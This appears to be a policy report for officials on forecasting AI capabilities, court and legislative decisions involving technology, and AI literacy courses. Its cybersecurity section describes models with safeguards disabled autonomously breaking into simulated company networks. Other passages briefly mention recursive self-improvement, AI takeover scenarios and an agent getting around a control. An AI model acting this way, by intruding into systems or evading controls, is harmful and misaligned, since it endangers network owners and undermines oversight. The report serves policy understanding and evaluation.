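Progress is slower or harder to see where software can't check the answer. Epoch AI found that the measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own staff could use in their research, and none of the designs was good enough. The best, from Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline, but a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly reports that six models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

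### What doubling means for a two-year bill

Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law and put it into force. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will double about 3.4 times in that period and grow about 11-fold. If it doubles every four months, it will double six times and grow 64-fold.

| Time that passes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
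|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | about 100 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times | about 1,000 times |

If a committee starts work when agents can do one-hour tasks, then on the slower trend agents would be able to do 11-hour tasks by the time its law takes effect. On the four-month trend, they would be able to do 64-hour tasks, well over a working week. Even with California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53, task length could grow threefold to tenfold between reviews.

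The table also helps show which errors matter. If METR's latest figure is double the true value, AI is one doubling behind METR's estimate, and the committee has four to seven more months. If the committee has the wrong doubling time, its two-year forecast could be off by a factor of six. The committee should therefore spend more time asking whether the recent trend will last than arguing about the latest model's exact horizon.

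This growth may not last, because developers could run short of chips, money or suitable training tasks. A formula fitted to past data can't predict when that would happen. The numbers in the bottom row are calculations, not predictions, and a horizon 64 times longer doesn't make a model 64 times as useful or dangerous. A bill's drafters could reasonably plan for both the seven-month and the four-month trend, and check how their rules would work if progress stopped.

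People tend to misjudge this kind of growth by expecting a quantity to keep rising by the same amount. Someone who saw the horizon go from one hour to eight in a year, a gain of seven hours, might expect 15 hours a year later instead of 64. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) studied this error at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In the first of three studies, carried out in the United States in late March 2020, they found that people thought of the virus's spread as roughly linear, conservatives more so than liberals. In the other two, they briefly instructed some participants to avoid the mistake. Those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and, as a result, supported social distancing more.

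This is encouraging for anyone designing a short course, since a few minutes of instruction changed people's views on a policy as well as their arithmetic. But the participants were members of the public thinking about a virus, with case numbers in the news every day, and no well-known experiment has repeated this with officials and AI. More support for a policy also isn't necessarily better judgement. Epidemics eventually slow down, and someone who has learned only that growth is faster than it feels could wrongly extend every curve forever. A good lesson for officials would include some curves that flatten, and test whether participants could give reasons for expecting a curve to flatten or keep rising.

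### Forecasts that were too slow

Officials who don't trust themselves to extend a curve can ask experts, but the experts' record is mixed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. It later scored the answers that had come due. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On the Brier score, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the superforecasters' forecast scored about 0.95 and the specialists' about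 0.84.

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them how well the best model would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. That section had only 15 problems, so the model got five right, and two lucky answers would have changed the score a lot. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, which an official who saw only the median wouldn't have known.

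The panel's forecast about mathematics is harder to judge. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions chosen in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved only one. In November 2026 another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. The forecast was above even odds and has a Brier score of only 0.16, where 0 is perfect, so it wasn't bad. But the timing was a surprise. Spreading the 60% evenly over the years from 2026 to 2040 gives 2026 a chance of 4%, and most of the experts probably thought the later years were more likely.

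Specialists who follow AI closely have made the same error within a year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by December, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed more than 100, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of about a working week suggests that her first forecast was too low. Her second may prove too high, although 2026 isn't over and METR may not be able to measure a horizon that long.

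### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. The post by ryan_greenblatt describes reasonably strong arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours. Progress in 2025 was faster than in earlier years, but without the large jump those arguments implied.

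The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, compared it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He calculated that the real horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The *AI 2027* trend implied horizons more than 110 times longer, and extending METR's chart to the same models implied horizons 33 and 41 times longer.

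Much of that gap probably comes from the difference between test tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supplied some of the data, and Faisal reports that the company found its models did worse on jobs its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. The ratios are unreliable because Naam had to convert scores from a different index of ability to get the METR figures, and because employees may have given the models some jobs that nobody could do. The direction of the gap is much harder to doubt, because the companies have little reason to make their own models look worse.

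Mowshowitz (2026) concludes almost the opposite in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He bases this on a METR study of Anthropic from early November, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

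Both writers could be right, because AI may speed up research a great deal by finishing many small jobs, even if it usually fails at long, messy ones. A legislator who hears that a forecast has "failed" or "come true" should ask which of its predictions the speaker checked, and against what data. The horizons on real work would tell someone worried about job losses more, while the speed of research matters more to someone worried about losing control of AI development.

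### A 23% that was not a probability

Officials can also misread a forecast if they don't know what question the forecasters were asked. In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel three descriptions of AI in 2030: "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. It asked what percentage of panel members, at the end of 2030, would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's summary at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and many readers took it that way.

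Two experts could both answer 23% and mean different things. The first is sure that progress will be middling and that 23 of every 100 panel members will describe it as rapid anyway. The second thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. A government would have little reason to make emergency plans if it accepted the first view and a strong reason if it accepted the second, but the survey recorded both as 23%. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025 after critics pointed this out.

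The three descriptions also gave the panel no option slower than "slow", which had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The survey's designers replied that members only had to pick the closest match. Some critics in 2025 thought it absurd to call so much progress by 2030 "slow". A year later the best models were completing half of METR's week-long software tasks, so the software part of the description may already have come true. An official who reads "experts expect slow progress" needs to look up how "slow" was defined in the survey.

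### How long "cannot yet" lasted in cybersecurity

Findings about what AI can't do go out of date as well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, "The Last Ones", which imitates a small, weakly defended network. An official briefed that month could fairly have written that AI had not yet been shown to break into a well-secured network alone.

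The institute then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the number of GPT-6.2 Astra runs at 12. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

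The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that the public versions have. No security team was watching the network, and in a real company someone might have noticed an attack that lasted five hours. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. If the true success rate under these conditions were 90%, a model would still succeed 12 times out of 12 about 28% of the time. Nobody knows how far the rate would fall with defenders present. The result therefore doesn't show that any subscriber could use the public versions to break into a bank.

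It does show that, about eight months after a model first broke into the weak network, officials could no longer safely assume that a model cannot break into a well-secured one alone. The fact that safeguards were missing is less reassuring than it may seem, because attackers could get a model without them if a thief stole its weights or a developer openly released a similar one. A regulator who relies on a negative finding can record the models tested, the conditions and the date, and require a new test whenever a stronger model comes out. With only annual testing, April's finding could have stayed in force until the following spring.

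## Court and government decisions in which a misunderstanding of technology mattered

An official's misunderstanding of technology, even a serious one, does no harm if no decision depends on it. To blame a bad decision on a misunderstanding, we would need to show that the official believed something false and would have decided differently without that belief. This is hard to show. In most of five well-known decisions about copyright, AI laws and evidence, lawyers' tactics, lobbying, haste or concealment explain the outcome at least as well as a misunderstanding does.

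### Is training a model like teaching children to write?

In June 2025, two judges on the same federal court in California ruled two days apart on whether AI companies could train models on books without the authors' permission. US copyright law permits some unauthorised copying as "fair use", which courts assess by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

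In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but wrote that such training would probably be illegal in most cases.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed openly about whether training an AI model is like teaching children to write. The authors suing Anthropic argued that models trained on their books would lead to an explosion of competing works. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well". Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because one person with an AI model can generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them.

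Alsup described how Anthropic broke the books into fragments and how training mapped the statistical relationships between them, which doesn't suggest that he thought a model was like a child. He also accepted, for the sake of argument, that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. This assumption was more favourable to the authors than the evidence in the Meta case, where neither side's expert reported getting more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of the model. He wrote that Anthropic had reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study", but this is doubtful. Developers of modern language models rarely do it because a model needs the endings to write normal sentences, though correcting this detail wouldn't have changed the result.

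Alsup also assumed that the explosion of competing works would happen. He ruled for Anthropic anyway, because he thought copyright law doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria thought it does, reasoning that someone who buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other. The two judges disagreed about the law, and learning more about neural networks probably wouldn't have changed that.

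The schoolchildren comparison does draw attention away from the technology's scale. Chhabria pointed out that older fair-use cases usually involved one new work, which could do little indirect harm to the original's sales, whereas a model can generate millions. But his view that this would hurt authors' sales was a prediction. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Meta released Llama 3, and the authors had offered almost no evidence of their own. Chhabria acknowledged that courts "can't decide cases based on general understandings" and ruled against the side he thought had the better potential argument. He also explained that the right comparison is with a model trained only on books out of copyright. Such a model might flood the market too, so authors need to show how much more harm results from developers using their books.

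Authors' groups also disagree about this. The Authors Guild welcomed Chhabria's rejection of what it called a flawed comparison. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) criticised his theory, arguing that the evidence so far suggests AI tends to enhance human work more than replace it. Because the belief behind Alsup's ruling was disputed, I wouldn't call it a misunderstanding.

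The lawyers' choices explain both rulings better than pressure from the industry, which is an unlikely explanation because federal judges have their jobs for life. The authors suing Anthropic had argued that training its model was like training a person to read and write, and that they could therefore forbid it. Alsup used the comparison against them, reasoning that no author can charge readers each time they remember a book. The authors also never alleged that Anthropic's chatbot had given users infringing text. In the Meta case, the authors' complaint left out the argument that might have won.

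The comparison affected Anthropic's finances less than the headlines implied, because the company's liability came from how it had obtained the books. Alsup sent the claims over Anthropic's library of more than seven million pirated copies to trial, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle them.

### Laws that count computing operations

Legislators had used the amount of computing in training as a rough proxy for danger before California's SB 53. The main examples differ in what else they look at:

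| Law | Computing threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations | The Commission can add models below the line, and developers can argue for an exemption |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Training must have cost over $100 million |
| California's SB 53 (signed 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | The fuller duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |

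The drafters had sensible reasons to use a count of operations. The count is easy to predict and verify, and a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. Tests of dangerous abilities would be more relevant, but developers can only run them once a model exists, and they can keep disputing the results.

The EU's legislators treated training computation as only a rough indicator of danger. A recital in the AI Act describes it as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and provides for the computation threshold to change as methods improve. The Act only presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk".

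In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

A Chinese company soon gave him some support. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and it came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on many mathematics and programming tests. The usual estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

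training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and "active" parameters are those it uses for each token. DeepSeek's technical report on R1's base model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1 added relatively little computation.

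Better training methods also make a fixed threshold outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold can then miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently, and it can also capture ordinary models as developers' budgets grow. When the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, very few models were above it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

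Newsom was therefore right about the weakness of the threshold. But this may not have been why he vetoed the bill, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places its main duties on the largest companies. The two bills differed mostly in what they required. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian members of Congress. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds, but SB 1047's stricter duties and the lobbying against them better explain the veto.

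Politics and time pressure also influenced the EU's choice. France, Germany and Italy had pushed in November 2023 for companies to regulate themselves, and negotiators reached a compromise in a very long session the following month. A number that everyone could check was easier to agree on than a definition of danger. California's yearly review of its definitions and the Commission's power to amend its threshold are the right response to that weakness, as long as officials use them.

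### Two court orders drafted with AI

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer then wrote to him that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named plaintiffs who were not part of the lawsuit and quoted words that were not in the law.

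Neither judge gave the public a full explanation at first. Wingate described his errors as clerical. In October Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask both judges whether they or their staff had used AI, and the committee published their answers later that month.

Neals wrote that a law student interning for him had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling him. His chambers and the student's law school had already banned this, but he had only told his staff about the chambers' ban verbally. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the court's public files. In both chambers, the draft went out before the usual review.

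If anyone mistakenly believed that text from an AI tool can be trusted without checking each case and quotation, it was most likely the intern or the clerk. Neither has publicly explained their thinking. They may have known that the tools invent things and expected someone else to check. Neals understood the risk well enough to have banned the tools.

Haste and weak procedures therefore explain these errors better than the judges' ignorance of AI. A temporary restraining order like Wingate's is urgent, and both chambers issued unfinished drafts as official orders. But the judges wrote their letters while under criticism and had some reason to present the problem as a junior colleague's lapse. No one outside their chambers has tested their accounts.

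The direct damage was limited. Wingate issued a corrected order that still blocked the law. Neals put his ban in writing, and Wingate began requiring a second person to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cite. These checks would catch a fake quotation whether it came from ChatGPT or from a clerk's mistake, and they would work even if the judge had never taken one of the AI courses now offered to courts. A course for judges alone wouldn't have reached either of the people who used the tools.

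### Rule 707 and the search for a definition

Rule 702, which requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, already covers experts who rely on AI. The federal evidence committee wrote draft Rule 707 for AI output that reaches a jury without an expert. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives an extreme example in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

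The first draft of Rule 707, which Law360 quotes, applied the expert standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted "basic scientific instruments". Critics focused on the phrase "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly advocacy group, pointed out in its comment (WLF (2026)) that, taken literally, the phrase covers a computer printout. Others had the same worry about emails, dashcam videos and fetal heart monitors.

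Many of these objections came from misreading the rule's second condition. A dashcam video records events rather than offering an expert's opinion about them, so the rule would not have applied. The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, made this point repeatedly in his notes on the comments, which are in the May 2026 papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Critics could have made this legal mistake even with a good understanding of machine learning.

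According to the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 3 of the 59 written comments received by the deadline supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee then rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and borrowed a definition from a 2020 federal law, which describes it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

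This solves the problem of the printout but creates others. A spreadsheet that predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed seems to fit the definition, though few people would call it AI. A language model's summary of 10,000 bank records is the sort of evidence the committee had in mind, yet a lawyer could argue that a summary is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. An engineer might reply that the model produced every word by prediction, so the definition covers all text from language models. The committee had similar trouble with its separate draft on deepfakes, where one member said he couldn't tell from the definition of generative AI what it was meant to cover.

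It may be better to describe the evidence and leave out the technology. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions". This would cover the bank summary's conclusions but not the email, and judges wouldn't have to decide what counts as AI. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor who works on law and computing, told the committee that existing definitions of AI were good enough and not worth agonising over.

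The committee's draft note contains one real misunderstanding of AI. It says that sometimes nobody can say how a system reached its result "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself". In fact, every frontier model is hard to explain from the start because of how developers train it. A judge who took the note literally might ask whether a system had programmed itself, hear that it had not, and wrongly conclude that its workings could be explained.

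The mistake would probably do little harm, because the advice that follows is sound. Under the draft, judges should reject most unexplained results unless the party offering them can show that the process has a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Judges can apply that test without knowing why a model is hard to explain.

In 2024, a New York court that had no such rule ran one good test and one bad test of an AI tool. In the *Weber* case, an expert had checked his calculation of damages with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it asked the same question, which was a good reason to doubt the expert's check. It also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and got the reply that experts should always verify them. That reply is weak evidence about the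 system, as was Gemini's "confirmation" of what was in its training data. The court still reached a sensible result, because the expert couldn't explain his method.

By the end of 2026 the rule's future was still undecided. In May the committee had liked a version that would normally require an expert, but decided to consult specialists before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the committee scheduled an October symposium to discuss whether the rule was needed at all. Bellin has already written that the proposal did not survive public comment, although the committee had not formally abandoned it.

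Trouble with the definition was only part of the reason. Some commenters thought the problem was still too rare to justify a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union replied that prosecutors already have police officers testify about tools the officers don't understand. Commenters also had a stake in the outcome. Proskauer notes that the main association of plaintiffs' lawyers, who would have to pay for more experts, called the rule overly broad. One supporter was developing software that he said would satisfy the rule. The procedure is also slow even when everyone agrees, because a draft has to pass several committees, the Supreme Court and Congress. Without a rule, a defendant facing an AI system's conclusion depends more on the judge to ask how often the system is wrong.

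### The presumption that convicted sub-postmasters

The Post Office cases in England show what can happen when courts don't ask whether a computer system is reliable. In 1999 the Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster who ran the branch make up the money, and it often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them after prosecutions by the Post Office. Horizon didn't use AI, but it did make errors, and sub-postmasters often had no way to find them.

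Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement, relying on the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from people entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed it in a 1999 act, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

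That belief was wrong about Horizon. In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 40 branches. It could make an account look balanced on the sub-postmaster's screen while the Post Office's records showed a loss or a gain, so an ordinary user had no chance of noticing the error. The note of their discussion also included a warning that news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon was unreliable, but the Post Office had not disclosed the note.

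The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, and the software wrongly shows a large shortfall in one account in 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year among 144,000 accounts. If dishonest staff cause another 14, half of the people under suspicion are innocent, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. A court can't work out that proportion if it hears only that the system is very reliable. It needs to know how often a shortfall like the one in the case comes from a software fault, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records to answer that.

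In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained many bugs and that its earlier version had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more by statute in 2024. By then people had lost their homes, businesses and freedom. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

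Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of officials acting on a false belief about technology, and it had by far the worst consequences. But the belief alone doesn't explain the scandal. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them. Evidence could overturn the presumption, but the people who had that evidence were also the prosecutors. The Post Office had strong reasons to defend a system its whole business depended on.

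Keeping the old requirement might not have prevented the convictions either. Courts had not applied it very strictly. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working and did not require a computer expert. Someone at Fujitsu would probably have signed a statement that Horizon was working. A rule requiring prosecutors to hand over error logs and records of known bugs would have been more useful, as would a judge asking for them.

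In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how courts should treat evidence produced by software. Like the American committee, it had to decide what to cover, and it suggested leaving out evidence such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The revised American rule might not have helped Misra, because a program that adds up a branch's transactions isn't obviously making a "prediction", and the rule applies only to conclusions that would otherwise need an expert. A judge who distrusts AI but assumes that ordinary software works could repeat the error.

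### What other decisions might show

All five cases are well known because something went wrong or because people argued about them. Lawyers found the errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi orders by reading them closely, and similar errors may go unnoticed in orders that nobody had a reason to check. Officials who recognize a bad technical claim usually leave no record that anyone would study. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often misunderstandings affect decisions, or whether they are getting more common.

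There is no known case of an official facing the same decision again with better knowledge of the technology. Newsom's two decisions on the same threshold come close, but the bills differed and the decisions were a year apart. Alsup and Chhabria ruled on similar facts in the same week, and both had detailed accounts of the technology, but they disagreed about the law.

Researchers could better estimate how often misunderstandings of AI change decisions by selecting decisions at random and asking technical experts to mark false statements about AI, without telling them which side had won. Lawyers could then judge whether correcting each statement would have changed the result. The estimate would still depend on the lawyers' opinion of what a better-informed official would have done. A randomised trial of training for officials would test directly whether better-informed officials decide differently.

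## What existing courses teach and the results they report

Officials can already choose from many short courses on AI. Most teach people to use AI at work. Overseeing the companies that make AI is a different skill, and a regulator could be very good at reading safety reports but bad at writing prompts. Organisers tend to call both skills "AI literacy".

### Courses in using AI

The Government AI Campus, one of the largest programmes, offered four free online courses for public servants by July 2025, according to Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025). They are an introduction to AI in government, a course for leaders, a course about healthcare, and a course on "AI fundamentals" that covers how AI works, its risks and its regulation. Registrations for the Campus's online events give some idea of what officials want to learn. An event on using AI tools in government work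 had 2,757 registrations, one on using AI to speed up work had 2,408, and one on lessons from AI regulation around the world had 845.

There are good reasons to teach officials how to use AI. When Apolitical, a training organisation, polled 304 public servants in its community in July 2025, 82% used generative AI at work but only 25% had received training in it. People in that community probably use AI more than their colleagues do, but the gap still suggests that many officials are using chatbots for government work without training.

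For American courts, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute have developed a free programme called AI Literacy for Courts. NCSC's *Building AI literacy with role-based learning* lists more than 20 resources, such as videos, webinars and guidance documents. Eight are for everyone, and the rest are tailored to judges, administrators, staff attorneys, court reporters, clerks or interpreters. The resources mostly cover using AI safely for work such as translation and legal research. According to the State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly*, the more advanced material also covers deepfake evidence, which a judge may have to rule on even if she never uses AI.

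Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who took an NCSC course, told Law360 that it was "sort of helpful for judges who are new to all this" and recommended it for the basics and the ethics. WashU Law's *Legal AI Education and Training for Judicial Personnel* outlines a course that includes live demonstrations of AI tools and covers the problems AI causes with evidence and current lawsuits over AI. This course is closer to what a judge needs for the fraud trial with the AI-generated accounting report.

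Parliaments have also concentrated on their own use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026) describes programmes in three countries. The French National Assembly trains staff to follow a charter that allows them to put only public information into cloud-based AI tools and requires them to check all AI-assisted work. Austria's parliament teaches what AI can and can't do, the law, and personal responsibility. Zambia's National Assembly held a two-day workshop with the University of Pretoria and a national training institute, with different material for MPs, administrators and IT staff. It also appointed enthusiastic MPs and staff as "digital champions", on the theory that people trust a colleague's advice more than the IT department's.

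Christoph Konrath, who described the Austrian programme, said its purpose was to serve parliament well in a digital age, not to work faster. The Inter-Parliamentary Union also wants training to help members legislate on AI thoughtfully. But an MP could complete most of the training these parliaments describe and still not know how to judge a computing threshold in a bill.

### Courses closer to oversight

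Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025) describes the university's boot camps for people who write laws. The congressional version brings House and Senate staff from both parties to campus for three days. They attend sessions on what AI means for international security, work and health care, and visit Stanford laboratories. The first California version was a one-day course for 35 state policymakers on 6 December 2024. It covered the governance of large general-purpose models, AI in schools and government uses of AI.

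Neither event can cover its many subjects in much depth. The contacts may be as useful as the lectures, because a staffer drafting a bill six months later knows an expert she can call. Stanford HAI also works with the US General Services Administration and the White House budget office to run a longer online series for government employees. The 2024 series had eight sessions, including one on training language models cheaply.

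The most detailed syllabus for judges is the *Model Technology Curriculum for Judges*, which the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted in June 2026 as a template for national training schools. Each school decides how long its courses last. The AI programme has five parts: technical knowledge, current law and tools, judicial reasoning, evidence, and legal research. Judges learn how machine learning differs from software that follows written rules, how developers collect data, train a system and validate it, and why a system may be unreliable outside the conditions it learned from.

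The technical part also teaches that AI lacks intentionality, "semantic understanding and responsibility". A judge who remembers this is less likely to accept a chatbot's apology as the company's admission. But she could also conclude that a model never pursues an outcome its makers didn't ask for, which is the mistake of treating it as ordinary software. Teachers could avoid this by adding an example of an AI agent that got around a control.

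CEPEJ's best exercise has judges research the same legal problem using paper archives, ordinary databases and AI tools, then compare the results. At a seminar in Paris in February 2026, judges worked through a child maintenance case themselves while several AI systems answered the same question. The judges could see what the systems got right as well as what they got wrong.

The written case studies are less balanced. In all five that ask judges to assess an AI system's output, the output is faulty or suspect. One draft judgment cites cases that don't exist, another contains a factual error, and a bail tool seems to discriminate. A judge could do well on all five by always distrusting AI. Adding a few sound drafts would make judges distinguish good output from bad, and would show them what they lose by rejecting good work.

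The course that comes closest to teaching oversight, the first European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, was not mainly for officials. In September 2026, 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions attended the five-day seminar in East Sussex. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a syllabus that went from training and evaluations to agents and safeguards. The organisers linked each stage to the participants' own work, such as procurement and risk assessment, and to the points where vendors' safety claims fail.

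A regulator has to ask nearly the same questions. The seminar was aimed at people already responsible for law, compliance or risk in their organisations. A company's buyer who doubts a safety claim can choose another vendor, but a regulator has to decide whether the doubt is strong enough to justify a formal demand for evidence. Few legislators could spend five days away on one subject, so the format would probably suit their staff better.

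### A three-hour workshop for politicians

In *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians*, Hopsø and Svanæs describe a much shorter course, a three-hour session that they eventually want to offer to Norwegian MPs. They found no earlier research on how to teach lawmakers about AI, so they began by interviewing five AI experts and five people aged 18 to 27.

All the young people knew that AI models are trained, but only one could say anything about how. Most thought that an AI system for driving cars would also be a good language model. They also described AI in human terms, for example by calling ChatGPT "very kind" without noticing that its makers had designed it to seem so. A course has to correct the belief about driving systems carefully, because frontier models are general-purpose, and a politician who learned that every AI system does only one job would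 be worse prepared to regulate them.

Hopsø and Svanæs distilled the experts' answers into 22 things participants should learn, and designed five exercises. In one, participants get a board with pins that mark the sizes and prices of houses already sold. They stretch a string into the straight line that best fits the pins, then use it to predict the price of a 150-square-metre house. The pins are the training data and the string is the model. Training a frontier model also involves fitting a model to examples, but it adjusts a vast number of weights, while participants can adjust only the string's slope and height.

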